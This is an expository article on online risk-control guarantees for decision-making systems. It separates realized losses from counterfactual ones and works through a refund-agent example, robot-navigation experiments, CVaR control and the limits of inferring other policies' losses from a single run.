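# Realized and counterfactual risk in online guarantees for decision-making systems

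## Losses that happened and losses that would have happened

An online guarantee is a mathematical promise about how a decision-making system performs while it is in use. "Online" means that the system makes decisions one after another and can adjust itself between them. Under the guarantees discussed here, the system's average loss stays close to or below a level that its operator chose in advance. Some are sequence-wise, meaning that they assume nothing about probabilities and hold for every possible sequence of events, including one that an opponent has arranged. Statisticians first proved such guarantees for predictions. In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) extended them to decisions and tested them on simulated robots and stock trading.

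A guarantee of this kind concerns the losses that the system incurs on the run that happens. People who deploy a system usually also want to know whether a different setting would have caused less harm, or whether the previous method would have done better. Those comparisons involve losses that never occurred. The two kinds of loss are easy to confuse because each is expressed as an average between 0 and 1.

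### The decision loop

At each step, the system observes something, takes an action and incurs a loss, and then it may update itself before the next step. A loss is a number from 0 (nothing went wrong) to 1 (the worst outcome). In one of the simulations that Lekeufack and colleagues ran, a robot picks items off a conveyor belt, and the system controls the belt's speed. The loss at a step is the share of attempted grasps that fail, and the tolerated average is 0.05. If more than 5% of the grasps fail, the update slows the belt a little; if fewer fail, it speeds the belt up.

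The update rule, called the controller, adjusts a number called the control variable, written λ. Here a larger λ always means bolder decisions, although the robot-navigation experiment in the original work uses a larger λ for more caution. If the cautious decisions meet a safety condition, a theorem bounds the average loss that the controller allows for any sequence of events.

A policy is a rule that picks an action from what the system has observed so far. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) gives the usual statistical definition for a single decision, a rule that assigns a probability to each action based on the facts of the case. A rule that always takes the same action in the same circumstances gives that action probability 1. A controller together with the decisions it steers is also a policy, since the controller's λ depends only on the past. A run is one full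 execution of the loop, from the first step to the last, and its average loss is the sum of its losses divided by the number of steps.

### The refund agent

The example here is a customer-support agent that handles refund requests. AWS's *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025) describes a commercial one that can look up a caller's order, process a refund, and pass the caller to a live representative at any point. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported three further capabilities for the same product line. The agent in the example is simpler than any of these, and its decision rule is idealized.

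The agent estimates its chance of getting each request wrong. If the estimate is at most λ, it settles the request itself. Otherwise it hands the request to a person. The loss is 1 if the agent or person handling the request refuses a refund the shop owes or pays one it doesn't owe, and 0 otherwise. The run has 10,000 requests, and the company tolerates an average loss of 0.05, or 500 mishandled requests. Suppose that complaints and audits reveal every mistake and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that λ stays at 0.04 for the whole run.

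### Potential outcomes

Statisticians use potential outcomes to describe what would have happened. A refund request has two potential outcomes, the loss if the agent settles it and the loss if a person does. The company sees only the one that follows from the action chosen. If the agent handles the request, an audit may show that it wrongly refused the customer, but not what a person would have done.

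The number of potential outcomes grows over a run because the loss at each step can depend on every earlier action. Bojinov and Shephard (2017), in *Time series experiments and causal estimands*, worked out the notation for a single unit followed through time. Their data came from a hedge fund that randomly assigned its trading orders to human traders or computer algorithms, a choice similar to the one between person and agent. With two actions and three steps, there are 2³ = 8 possible paths of actions, and the experimenter sees the outcomes along only one. With 10,000 refund requests, the number of paths has 3,011 digits.

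The action at step $t$ is $a_t$, and $a_{1:t}$ is the list of actions from step 1 through step $t$. The loss at step $t$ is $\ell_t(a_{1:t})$. This notation covers all the ways earlier actions can affect the loss, such as by changing who writes in at step $t$ and what they ask for. Later actions cannot affect it.

### Four averages

The table gives invented figures for one run at λ = 0.04. The last column counts the mistakes that would have occurred if the other party had handled each request, taking the requests one at a time and leaving everything before each one unchanged. Only an all-knowing observer could fill in this column.

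| Agent's estimated chance of error | Requests | Handled by | Mishandled | Mistakes if the other party had handled them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.04 | 6,000 | Agent | 120 | 180 |
| Above 0.04, up to 0.10 | 2,000 | People | 140 | 100 |
| Above 0.10 | 2,000 | People | 160 | 400 |

**Realized risk** is the average of the losses that the deployed system incurred:

$$\hat R_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_{1:t}).$$

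Here $T$ is the number of steps, and the actions are the ones the system took. The run has 120 + 140 + 160 = 420 mistakes, so the realized risk is 0.042. Everything in this formula is in the company's records, and the online controller needs no other data. Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a batch version, which chooses λ once from a stored set of cases. To use it, someone has to work out what the loss would have been in each stored case under other values of λ.

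**The one-step counterfactual** is the loss that a different action would have caused at one step, with the recorded history before that step unchanged. For a different action $b$, this loss is $\ell_t(a_{1:t-1}, b)$. If a person refused a valid claim in a request from the middle row of the table, the realized loss is 1. If the agent would have paid that claim, the one-step counterfactual is 0.

One can average these losses to assess a whole policy. Let $\pi'$ be the alternative, and let $b_t$ be the action it picks at step $t$ given the recorded history. Its average one-step loss is

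$$R^{\text{step}}_T(\pi') = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_{1:t-1}, b_t).$$

If the company set λ = 0.10, the agent would also settle the 2,000 requests in the middle row. It would have made 100 mistakes on those requests, compared with the 140 that people made. The total would fall to 120 + 100 + 160 = 380, an average of 0.038. On this evidence, λ = 0.10 looks slightly better.

A one-step comparison is specific to the run it came from. Bojinov and Shephard call the difference between the two outcomes being compared the "contemporaneous causal effect", and they accept that the quantity being estimated changes with the path of past actions. If the agent had handled the first thousand requests differently, the later comparisons might have come out differently too.

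A system can have good realized figures but poor one-step figures. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a neighboring problem, in which a system issues a range of likely outcomes for each available action and then takes one action. A standard method keeps the share of realized outcomes that fall inside their ranges near its target on every sequence. In one of the paper's examples, the target was 90%, and some actions could have a probability as low as one in a thousand. If the system had taken the worst-served action every time, the ranges would have contained only about 42% of the outcomes. The rounds on which a system picks an action can differ from the rest, so success on those rounds may not be representative of all rounds.

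**The whole-run counterfactual** is the average loss that a different policy would have incurred had it been in charge from the start, with customers and everyone else responding to it. Write $a'_{1:t}$ for the actions that $\pi'$ would have taken on the requests that would then have arrived:

$$R^{\text{run}}_T(\pi') = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a'_{1:t}).$$

The last two formulas use different histories. The one-step average evaluates the alternative's choices on the history that the deployed system produced, while the whole-run average evaluates them on the history that the alternative would have produced itself.

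**The baseline's loss**, written $R^{\text{base}}_T$, is the average loss under the policy that would be in place without the system, here people deciding every request. This loss is also a whole-run counterfactual, and it has its own complication, discussed below.

### When customers react

If the shop runs again with λ = 0.10 from the first request, nothing changes for the first 5,000 requests, and the agent and the staff together make 190 mistakes, half of the 380 above. By then some customers have noticed that the agent pays borderline claims on the spot, where a person used to ask for a photograph. From then on, one request in ten is a doctored claim. These claims resemble the honest borderline ones, so the agent's estimates for them fall between 0.04 and 0.10 and it settles them all. It wrongly pays half of the 500 doctored claims, which adds 250 mistakes. The other 4,500 requests go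 as before and add 171. The total is 611 mistakes in 10,000 requests, so the whole-run counterfactual is 0.061.

For the same alternative setting, one calculation gives an average loss of 0.038, which is below the realized 0.042, and the other gives 0.061, which is above the tolerance. Both are arithmetically correct. They differ because the one-step average changes the agent's decisions but keeps the recorded requests, which came from customers who had dealt with a more cautious agent.

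Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, make this point about regret, a learner's loss measured against that of some alternative. They observe that the usual comparison describes a peculiar situation in which the world reacts to the actions the learner took while the learner secretly plays others. They prove that this matters with a small example in which the first loss is always 0, and every later loss is 1 if the first action was a particular one and 0 otherwise. In refund terms, suppose that settling the first request ruins the following 9,999, and that the agent settled it. The realized risk is 0.9999. The one-step average for handing over every request is also 0.9999, because settling the first request has already ruined the rest. The whole-run counterfactual for handing over every request is 0.

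The two averages are equal when the loss at each step depends only on the action at that step and earlier actions don't affect later requests. These conditions may roughly hold for a short run with customers who never return or talk to each other, but they seem doubtful for a shop with regular customers.

The same issue arose in the advertising system of the search engine Bing. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) wanted to know how the system would have performed if a different model had scored the ads. They distinguish this from how it would have performed if the model had changed "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". The second question is far easier to answer from stored data, but it requires what they call an isolation assumption, that the outcome of one page view does not affect the others. They acknowledge that this holds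 only up to a point, because too many irrelevant ads can teach users to ignore ads altogether, and the damage may take weeks to become measurable. They advise stating the assumption openly and tracking other signs of trouble alongside revenue, such as human ratings of ad relevance.

The baseline also depends on how customers react to the agent. Had people read the 10,000 recorded requests, they would have mishandled 180 + 140 + 160 = 480 of them, or 0.048. But those requests came from customers who knew they were writing to a machine. Setting λ below zero would not fix this, since every customer would still meet the agent before reaching a person. *No one is watching* (Espartel, Rohden and Araújo, 2026) offers some evidence that this matters. In a pilot study and three experiments, people dealing with an AI agent reported stronger intentions to behave unethically than people dealing with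 a human employee. Participants felt less judged by the machine, and the effect was strongest among those with a weak moral identity who thought detection unlikely. The participants reported intentions rather than filing claims, so the size of the effect in a real shop is unknown.

Suppose that fewer customers inflate their claims when people are in charge from the first message, and that the staff therefore make 90 fewer mistakes. The baseline's loss is then 390 in 10,000, or 0.039. The loss could also be higher, because the staff would face all 10,000 requests instead of 4,000, and hurried clerks make more mistakes.

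At the end of the run, the company has one of these figures, 0.042. Its managers want to know whether the agent is within the tolerance of 0.05 and bound to stay there, whether it would do better at λ = 0.10, and whether the shop would mishandle fewer requests without the agent.

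## The bound on realized loss and how it is proved

In the run above, λ stayed at 0.04. If the requests had become harder, the agent would have made more mistakes without changing its behavior. A controller adjusts λ after every request. Lekeufack and colleagues proved that this keeps the average loss below the tolerance plus a margin that shrinks as the run goes on, provided that the cautious settings are safe. The proof needs only arithmetic, and it shows that the bound depends little on the quality of the agent.

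### The update rule

Let ε be the tolerated average loss, $\ell_t$ the realized loss at step $t$, and η the step size, a positive number that the operator picks. After each step the controller sets

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\varepsilon - \ell_t).$$

With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.05, a correctly handled request raises λ by 0.0025 and a mistake lowers it by 0.0475. One mistake therefore cancels 19 successes, so λ returns to its starting value if exactly one request in 20 is handled wrongly. The rule uses each loss before the next request arrives, so the example now also assumes that audits are instant.

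The rule comes from adaptive conformal inference, a prediction method that Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Conformal prediction turns a forecast into a set of plausible answers, sized to contain the true answer a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. Most earlier versions assumed that the order of the data carries no information, which fails when markets or customers change. Gibbs and Candès instead make the next set larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a hit. They proved that the share of misses approaches the target on any sequence. With their settings (a 10% target and a step size of 0.005), the share of misses must be within 0.181 of the target after 1,000 predictions and within 0.018 after 10,000. They tested the method on daily stock volatility. A version with a fixed error setting failed to cover the volatility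 of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version's coverage stayed near 90%.

In *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (2022), Feldman, Ringel and colleagues kept the update but allowed any bounded loss in place of hits and misses. In one test, a model estimated the distance to every point in a camera image of a road and gave an interval for each pixel. The loss was the share of pixels whose true distance fell outside the interval, and the target was 20%. Over 2,000 test images, the intervals contained the true distance for 80.00% of pixels. Lekeufack and colleagues then applied the rule directly to decisions, without using prediction sets.

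### The theorem

The theorem has one main premise, which Lekeufack and colleagues call being eventually safe. It requires three numbers: a cautious setting $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$, a loss level $\varepsilon^{\text{safe}}$ and a number of steps $K$. Whenever λ stays at or below $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$ for $K$ steps in a row, the average loss over those steps must be at most $\varepsilon^{\text{safe}}$, whatever inputs and outcomes occur. (The printed definition refers to the first $K$ steps, but the proof uses it for any $K$ consecutive steps.)

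The premise allows caution to take effect after a delay. A robot moving at speed can't stop at once, so the first cautious step may still go badly. Earlier results of this type required $K = 1$, so caution had to work immediately.

Suppose that the premise holds with $\varepsilon^{\text{safe}} \le \varepsilon$, and that the controller starts no lower than $\lambda^{\text{safe}} - \eta$. Then for every $t$ from $K$ onward,

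$$\hat R_t \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{(\lambda_1 - \lambda^{\text{safe}})/\eta + K}{t}.$$

The numerator doesn't change during the run, so the margin above ε shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. A less cautious starting value, a smaller step size or a slower fallback makes the margin larger. The condition on the starting value is for convenience, and Lekeufack and colleagues sketch how to get a similar bound without it.

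### The proof

The first half of the proof adds up the updates. Each one changes λ by $\eta(\varepsilon - \ell_s)$, so after $t$ steps

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_1 + \eta\sum_{s=1}^{t}(\varepsilon - \ell_s) = \lambda_1 + \eta t\,(\varepsilon - \hat R_t).$$

Solving for the average loss gives

$$\hat R_t = \varepsilon + \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_{t+1}}{\eta t}.$$

This is an identity, so it is true of every run, whether or not the premise holds. In effect, λ is a running count of the mistakes beyond the allowance. If the refund agent's λ starts at 0.3 and ends at 0.2, the number of requests the shop has mishandled exceeds 5% of the total by exactly two, because 0.1/0.05 = 2.

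The average loss can exceed ε by a large amount only if λ has fallen far. The second half of the proof shows that λ never falls below $\lambda^{\text{safe}} - K\eta$. Suppose it did, and let $t$ be the first step at which this happened.

1. Losses and ε both lie between 0 and 1, so λ moves by at most η per step. It must therefore have been below $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$ at each of the $K$ steps before $t$. The condition on the starting value ensures that there were $K$ such steps.
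2. By the premise, the average loss over those $K$ steps was at most $\varepsilon^{\text{safe}}$, which is at most ε.
3. If the average loss over a stretch is at most ε, the updates in that stretch add up to zero or more. So $\lambda_t$ is at least as large as $\lambda_{t-K}$.
4. But then $\lambda_{t-K}$ was already below $\lambda^{\text{safe}} - K\eta$, and $t$ was not the first such step. This is a contradiction.

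Putting the lowest possible value, $\lambda^{\text{safe}} - K\eta$, in place of $\lambda_{t+1}$ in the identity gives the theorem.

The proof uses only the losses that the system incurred, so the bound would be the same whatever losses the other actions would have caused. The batch version of the method, by contrast, needs the losses of those other actions to choose λ.

The proof also doesn't depend on where the losses come from. The loss $\ell_t$ may depend on every earlier action, so customers may learn how the agent behaves and change what they send. If the controller had been running when customers began doctoring claims in the earlier example, the extra mistakes would have lowered λ until the agent handed those claims to people. The theorem holds however customers react, as long as people still handle the claims well enough to satisfy the premise.

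### The refund agent with a controller

To use the theorem, the company needs a cautious setting whose error rate it can bound. The agent's estimated chance of error is never exactly zero, so it hands over every request when λ is 0 or below, and $\lambda^{\text{safe}} = 0$. The staff in the earlier table would have mishandled 480 of the 10,000 recorded requests, an average of 2.4 in every 50. That is too many, because a tolerance of 0.05 with $K = 50$ allows at most two errors in any 50. Suppose instead that a second person checks each handed-over request, so that people make at most one error in any 50 consecutive handed-over requests. Then $K = 50$ and $\varepsilon^{\text{safe}} = 1/50 = 0.02$.

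The controller starts at $\lambda_1 = 0.3$, a bold setting at which the agent settles any request that it thinks it has at least a 70% chance of getting right. With η = 0.05, the bound after 10,000 requests is

$$0.05 + \frac{0.3/0.05 + 50}{10{,}000} = 0.05 + \frac{56}{10{,}000} = 0.0556,$$

or 556 mishandled requests, 56 more than the tolerance allows. The same 56 apply to shorter runs, where they matter more. After 1,000 requests the bound is 0.106, more than twice the tolerance. The margin falls below 0.001 only after 56,000 requests.

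Most of the 56 comes from $K$, because the general proof allows for losses early in a cautious stretch that later steps make up for. An operator who knows enough about the fallback can get a tighter bound. In this example, the staff make at most one error in any 50 handed-over requests, so λ can't fall as far as the general proof allows. One mistake can take it from just above zero to nearly −0.0475, and a second, by the staff, to nearly −0.095. The staff must then handle the next 49 handed-over requests correctly, and 38 of them are enough to bring λ back to zero. Putting −0.095 into the identity gives a margin of 7.9 mistakes, so the shop mishandles at most 507 requests in 10,000.

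### What the premise assumes

To establish the premise, the company has to know how the cautious settings would perform, including on future requests, and it can't learn this from the controller. The premise is easy to establish for prediction sets, since a set that contains every possible answer never misses. For decisions, Lekeufack and colleagues write that the existence of a safe option "is not guaranteed, and requires domain-specific knowledge". In their robot simulations, pedestrians sometimes walked into a robot that had stopped because it could find no safe path.

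The proof applies the premise only to stretches in which λ did stay low for $K$ steps. If the agent does well from the start, λ may never get that low, and the bound holds without the premise being tested. But the company has to rely on the premise in advance, so it is a counterfactual claim about what would happen if the agent handed over everything for 50 requests in a row, at any point in the run and after anything that customers might have learned. The company could gather evidence by sending every request to people for a month and counting the errors. A low error count would support the premise, but it would not show that people could cope with a large number of expertly forged receipts.

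If the premise fails, the controller still makes the agent more cautious, but the added caution no longer reduces the loss. Suppose forged receipts cause people to mishandle 8% of the requests handed to them. Once the agent hands over every request, λ keeps falling, by an average of 0.0015 per request. The average loss tends to 0.08, and no setting of λ can reduce it.

Sometimes the premise can be proved from other assumptions. Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, prove it for a robot that avoids moving pedestrians. Their controller uses predicted movements to restrict where the robot may go, and λ loosens or tightens the restriction. They assume that the prediction error never exceeds some fixed amount, that the restriction is not too sensitive to such errors, and that the robot always has at least one permitted move. Under these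 assumptions, a low enough λ brings their loss below any chosen level in a single step. In one of their test scenes, the last assumption held for step sizes up to 1, but with larger steps the robot sometimes had no permitted move.

The theorem also requires $\varepsilon^{\text{safe}}$ to be no larger than ε, so an agent that always handed over its requests would already keep its average loss within the tolerance. In the refund example, the premise implies a tighter limit. The 10,000 requests contain 200 blocks of 50, with at most one error in each, so constant handover would lead to at most 200 mistakes, while the theorem's bound for the controller is 556. If the company cared only about mistakes, it would have no reason to let the agent settle anything.

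The case for the agent must then rest on some other benefit, such as paying honest customers in seconds or needing fewer staff. The theorem doesn't measure either of these. Lekeufack and colleagues suggest having the system choose the most useful decision among those whose predicted loss is at most λ, but they add that "no guarantees on utility are provided".

### Why the average settles near the tolerance

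The theorem bounds the average loss from above, but the identity in its proof can also bound it from below. If λ stays within fixed limits, the fraction in the identity shrinks toward zero, so the average loss converges to ε. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) studies updates of this form in general. Its argument, applied to the controller, shows that the average loss converges to ε if and only if the magnitude of λ grows more slowly than the number of steps.

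The eventually safe premise keeps λ from falling without limit, and λ also stays bounded above if very bold settings reliably lose more than ε. Feldman and colleagues assume both this and a safe fallback, which lets them prove that the average loss converges to the target itself. The upper bound can fail if a system loses less than ε even at its boldest settings. If the refund agent settled every request and mishandled only 1% of them, λ would rise by about 0.002 per request for the whole run, and the average loss would stay near 0.01.

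Ordinarily, we can infer little about the agent from a realized risk of 0.05. Suppose two shops use the controller, and λ ends each run at its starting value. The identity then implies that each shop mishandled exactly 500 of its 10,000 requests. The table shows how different the shops could be.

| | Settled by the agent | Agent's mistakes | Handled by people | People's mistakes | Realized risk |
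|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop with a good agent | 8,500 | 470 | 1,500 | 30 | 0.05 |
| Shop with a poor agent | 1,000 | 320 | 9,000 | 180 | 0.05 |

The second agent gets almost a third of its requests wrong. The controller has responded by giving it few requests. Because λ keeps rising as long as the total error rate is below 5%, the careful staff's accuracy can offset the agent's remaining mistakes.

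In trading simulations by Lekeufack and colleagues, a controller limited an automated trader's yearly losses to 25%, first with forecasts slightly better than chance and then with forecasts slightly worse. Losses stayed at the limit even with the worse forecasts, but returns were high only with the better ones. On Feldman and colleagues' road images, intervals with 80.00% coverage were 18 meters long on average. A method can even hit its target with no information about the data. The "Trivial Predictor" in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) does this by alternating between sets that contain every answer and sets that contain none.

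Keeping the average this close to ε also makes individual decisions less steady. If each of 10,000 requests went wrong independently with probability 0.05, the number of mistakes would typically differ from 500 by about 22 by chance. On longer runs, the typical difference would grow with the square root of the number of requests. A controller whose λ stays within fixed limits keeps the difference below a fixed number however long the run is. To do that, it has to offset chance variation by allowing more risk after a stretch with few mistakes and less after a stretch with many, even when nothing about the requests has changed.

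Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyze how this guarantee affects prediction sets. They require the gap between the realized share of misses and the target to shrink at least as fast as $T^{-\beta}$ on every sequence of $T$ cases. They then derive how often a method that meets this requirement must disagree with an ideal one that knows the true probabilities, when each case is an independent draw from the same source. The number of disagreements grows like $\sqrt{T}$ if β is at most 1/2, which is no faster than for any method that has to learn from data. Above 1/2 it grows like $T^{\beta}$. A constant step size corresponds to β = 1, so the disagreements remain a fixed share of all cases. An operator who expects calm conditions can shrink the step size over time, but the guarantee will be looser if conditions change.

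### A robot among recorded pedestrians

Lekeufack and colleagues' main experiment placed a simulated robot in a video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which contains overhead recordings of a university campus. The robot had to cross a busy area to reach a goal. At each moment it predicted where nearby people would go and chose a smooth path by weighing the distance to the goal against the distance to the nearest person. The control variable λ set the weight on avoiding people, so here a larger λ meant more caution. The loss was the negative of the distance to the nearest person, and the target was an average distance of at least two meters.

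They compared their controller with an aggressive planner that ignored people (λ = 0), a conservative planner with λ fixed at 1, and a planner that used adaptive conformal inference to draw a region around each predicted pedestrian and avoided all the regions. The table gives the results for one scene, with the adaptive conformal planner at the fastest of its three settings.

| Planner | Step size | Time to goal (seconds) | Collision | Smallest distance (meters) | Average distance (meters) |
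|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | – | 8.6 | Yes | 0.16 | 4.06 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.1 | 24.7 | Yes | 0.79 | 4.77 |
| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.0 | Yes | 0.61 | 3.30 |
| Conformal controller | 100 | 17.4 | No | 1.14 | 3.79 |
| Conformal controller | 500 | 17.3 | No | 1.12 | 3.99 |
| Conformal controller | 1,000 | 16.2 | No | 1.27 | 3.60 |
| Conservative | – | Never arrived | No | 2.27 | 6.29 |

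With a large enough step size, the conformal controller avoided collisions and arrived sooner than the planner that avoided whole regions. That planner often stopped because a wrong prediction about a distant pedestrian had enlarged its regions. The conformal controller responded only to people who came near the robot.

The guarantee can't explain these results, however. Every planner in the table kept an average distance of well over two meters, and the aggressive one averaged more than four meters and still hit someone. An average over the whole crossing includes long stretches with nobody nearby, so it can stay high despite one very close pass. The controller avoided collisions when its step size was large enough to react in time, a condition the theorem doesn't address.

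Huriot and Sibai tested their controller on the same dataset and found a similar gap between the average loss and the outcome. Their loss measures how much looser the robot's restriction was than it would have been with perfect predictions, so a lower target means more caution. In one scene they tried five targets, and the average loss was within 0.014 of the target each time. The robot was in collision for 0 frames of video at targets of −0.4, −0.2 and 0.2, 4 frames at a target of 0, and 18 frames at 0.4, compared with 14 frames when λ stayed fixed at zero. They state that their method bounds the average loss but does not guarantee that the robot avoids collisions.

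Both experiments compare several policies in the same scene, which a single real run does not allow. This is possible because the pedestrians' paths are recorded and stay the same whichever planner controls the robot. The results are whole-run counterfactuals for a world in which nobody reacts to the robot. Real pedestrians would step aside or stop to stare, and they might react differently to an aggressive robot than to a timid one.

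### Bounding the worst losses

An average can hide rare large losses, so an operator may want to limit the worst losses separately. Suppose the company assigns a loss to each mistake, and out of 100 requests, 95 go right, four have a loss of 0.1 each and one has a loss of 1. The average loss is 0.014, but the average of the worst five is 0.28, which gives a better idea of how bad a mistake can be. The average over the worst share of cases, here 5%, is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), and banks use it to measure financial risk.

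The basic controller can't bound this quantity because the proof relies on adding up the losses one step at a time. Whether a loss counts among the worst 5% depends on all the others. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, got around this with a formula that uses a cut-off $c$. For the worst share $1-\beta$ of $T$ losses,

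$$\text{CVaR} = \min_c \left\{ c + \frac{1}{(1-\beta)\,T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(\ell_t - c,\,0)\right\}.$$

In the example the worst share is 5% of 100 requests, and the cut-off $c = 0.1$ gives 0.1 + 0.9/5 = 0.28. For a given cut-off, the expression is an average of one term per step, which a controller can handle. The method therefore runs two updates. One adjusts λ as before, but with $c_t + \max(\ell_t - c_t, 0)/(1-\beta)$ in place of the loss. The other learns a good cut-off $c_t$ from past losses. The cut-off at a step does not affect the loss at that step, though it influences later decisions through λ. Once the losses are known, the method can calculate the value of the expression for those same losses with any other cut-off.

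Chen and colleagues prove that, on any sequence of $T$ steps, the CVaR of the realized losses exceeds its target by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$. This bound shrinks more slowly than the basic controller's, which has a rate of $1/T$. Over 10,000 steps, $1/\sqrt{T}$ is 0.01 and $1/T$ is 0.0001. They attribute the slower rate to the need to learn about rare events.

The researchers tested the method on a language model with a filter that shows only the replies a machine scores at or below λ for toxicity. The loss is the highest toxicity among the replies shown, or zero if none are shown, so withholding every reply is the safe fallback. They used a second classifier in place of human judges. The target was an average toxicity of 0.1 over the worst 15% of cases, and the realized figure stayed close to that even when the researchers made the candidate replies more toxic over time. A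 fixed threshold tuned on the first 1,000 samples filtered much more strictly than necessary, which kept the figure far below the target.

A second test used prices from 1991 to 2025, and λ was the share of a portfolio invested in US stocks, with the rest in government bonds. The average loss on the worst 15% of days stayed close to its target of 0.01 over the whole period. The same average over 180-day windows rose above its usual level during the dot-com crash, the 2008 financial crisis and the turbulence that began in 2020.

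## Why one run does not reveal what another policy would have lost

Suppose the refund agent has finished a run of 10,000 requests with the controller in charge. The shop mishandled 500 of them, so the realized risk is 0.05, which is within the theorem's limit of 556 mistakes. Before it had the agent, the shop used a simpler program that paid or refused each claim by fixed rules. A manager wants to know whether the shop would have made fewer mistakes with that program. Neither the record of the run nor the bound can settle this, for the following reasons:

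1. The bound concerns the record of one run: what the system observed, what it did and what losses followed.
2. Two worlds can produce the same record and still differ in the losses that other actions would have caused.
3. Therefore, nothing that one can compute from the record alone, including the bound, determines those other losses.

The first point follows from the proof of the bound, which uses only realized losses. The second needs an example.

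### Two worlds with the same record

The old program paid any claim that came with a valid order number. In the quiet world, nobody would have abused this, and the program would have mishandled 100 of the 10,000 requests. In the fraud world, a gang has a list of stolen order numbers but stays away while the agent is in charge, because the agent checks each order number against the customer's account. If the shop had kept the old program, the gang would have sent 2,900 of the 10,000 requests. The program would have paid all 2,900 and mishandled 100 of the others.

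| | Quiet world | Fraud world |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandled with the agent in charge | 500 | 500 |
| Theorem's limit for the agent | 556 | 556 |
| Mishandled if the shop had kept the old program | 100 | 3,000 |
| Effect of deploying the agent | 400 more mistakes | 2,500 fewer mistakes |

In both worlds, the same customers send the same messages on the same days, the agent makes the same decisions, and λ takes the same values. The gang never writes in, so it does not appear in the record. The staff are equally reliable in both worlds, so the theorem's premise holds in both. Any calculation the manager does with the record will give the same answer in either world.

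If the manager still has a copy of the old program, they could run it on the stored requests. If the audits establish which refunds the shop owed, this test gives 100 mistakes in both worlds. That is the one-step figure, and in the fraud world it is 2,900 fewer than the old program would have made. The manager can't run this test if the alternative is a person. Two worlds might differ only in whether a tired clerk would have refused a valid claim that the agent paid.

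We can also say how wrong an estimate must be. Let $H$ be the record and $f(H)$ any estimate of the old program's mistakes that uses only the record. Since $f(H)$ is the same number in both worlds,

$$|f(H) - 100| + |f(H) - 3000| \ge 2900,$$

so in at least one of the worlds the estimate is off by 1,450 or more.

Statisticians use the same test to decide whether data can answer a question. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) call a quantity identifiable if any two possible worlds that generate the same distribution of data also agree on the quantity. They note that the risk of a decision rule generally fails this test unless the same rule produced the data or one makes further assumptions. Because the test is defined on the whole distribution, even unlimited data would not determine a quantity that fails it. A longer run would therefore not help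 the manager, since the two worlds would still produce the same data if the gang stayed away for a million requests.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this limit for causal models. For any method that learns only from observations, there is a possible true model under which the method's expected error rate on interventions is at least half the largest disagreement about interventions between any two models that fit the observations perfectly. More observations reduce this minimum only if they include situations that had not occurred before.

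The researchers also demonstrated the problem with image classifiers. They trained networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits in which ink color corresponded to the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from those based on shape in 26% of cases. The original images could not have revealed this, because their color and shape always led to the same answer.

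*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) explains that a shop can't learn from its sales data alone what would happen if it doubled a price, because customers would react to the new price. The paper separates this question from the question of what would have happened if someone had acted differently in the past. Even a controlled experiment can't show how the patients who took a drug would have fared without it. Similarly, the shop could bring back the old program for a month and count its mistakes, but that wouldn't show how many it would have made on the 10,000 requests the agent has already handled.

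### What "every sequence" covers

A sequence-wise guarantee does not show that the old program would have met the bound if the shop had kept it. This is so even though the bound holds for every possible sequence of events, and keeping the program would have produced one such sequence. In the fraud world, the old program would have exceeded the bound by mishandling 30% of the requests.

The mistake concerns what the word "every" applies to. Write $c$ for the controller, $w$ for a world, and $C$ for the constant $(\lambda_1 - \lambda^{\text{safe}})/\eta + K$ from the theorem, which is 56 in the refund example. The theorem is

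$$\hat R_T(c, w) \le \varepsilon + \frac{C}{T} \quad \text{for every world } w \text{ that satisfies the premise.}$$

The inequality allows the world to vary but keeps $c$ fixed. To cover the old program, it would also have to hold for every policy. The proof gives no reason to expect that, because it adds up the controller's adjustments to λ, and the old program makes none. Lekeufack and colleagues write that their guarantees have "a retrospective flavor", since they concern the average over the observed history.

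The theorem does support some claims about what would have happened with different customers under the same policy. If the gang had attacked while the controller was in charge, the shop would still have mishandled at most 556 requests, provided that the staff could cope with the forged claims as the premise requires.

The theorem also applies to any other controller that meets its conditions. If the company had started at λ = 0.1 instead of 0.3, the constant would have been 52 and the limit 552 mistakes. But a lower limit doesn't imply fewer mistakes, so either starting value could have led to the better run.

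### The most harm the agent can have added

One comparison holds in every world that satisfies the premise. Losses are never negative, so the average loss of any other policy $\pi'$ is at least 0. Therefore

$$\hat R_T - R^{\text{run}}_T(\pi') \;\le\; \hat R_T \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{C}{T}.$$

Before the run, the company can be sure that the agent will cause at most 556 more mistakes than any other policy, even a perfect one. After the run, it can replace 556 with the realized number, 500. The same reasoning applies to the one-step average.

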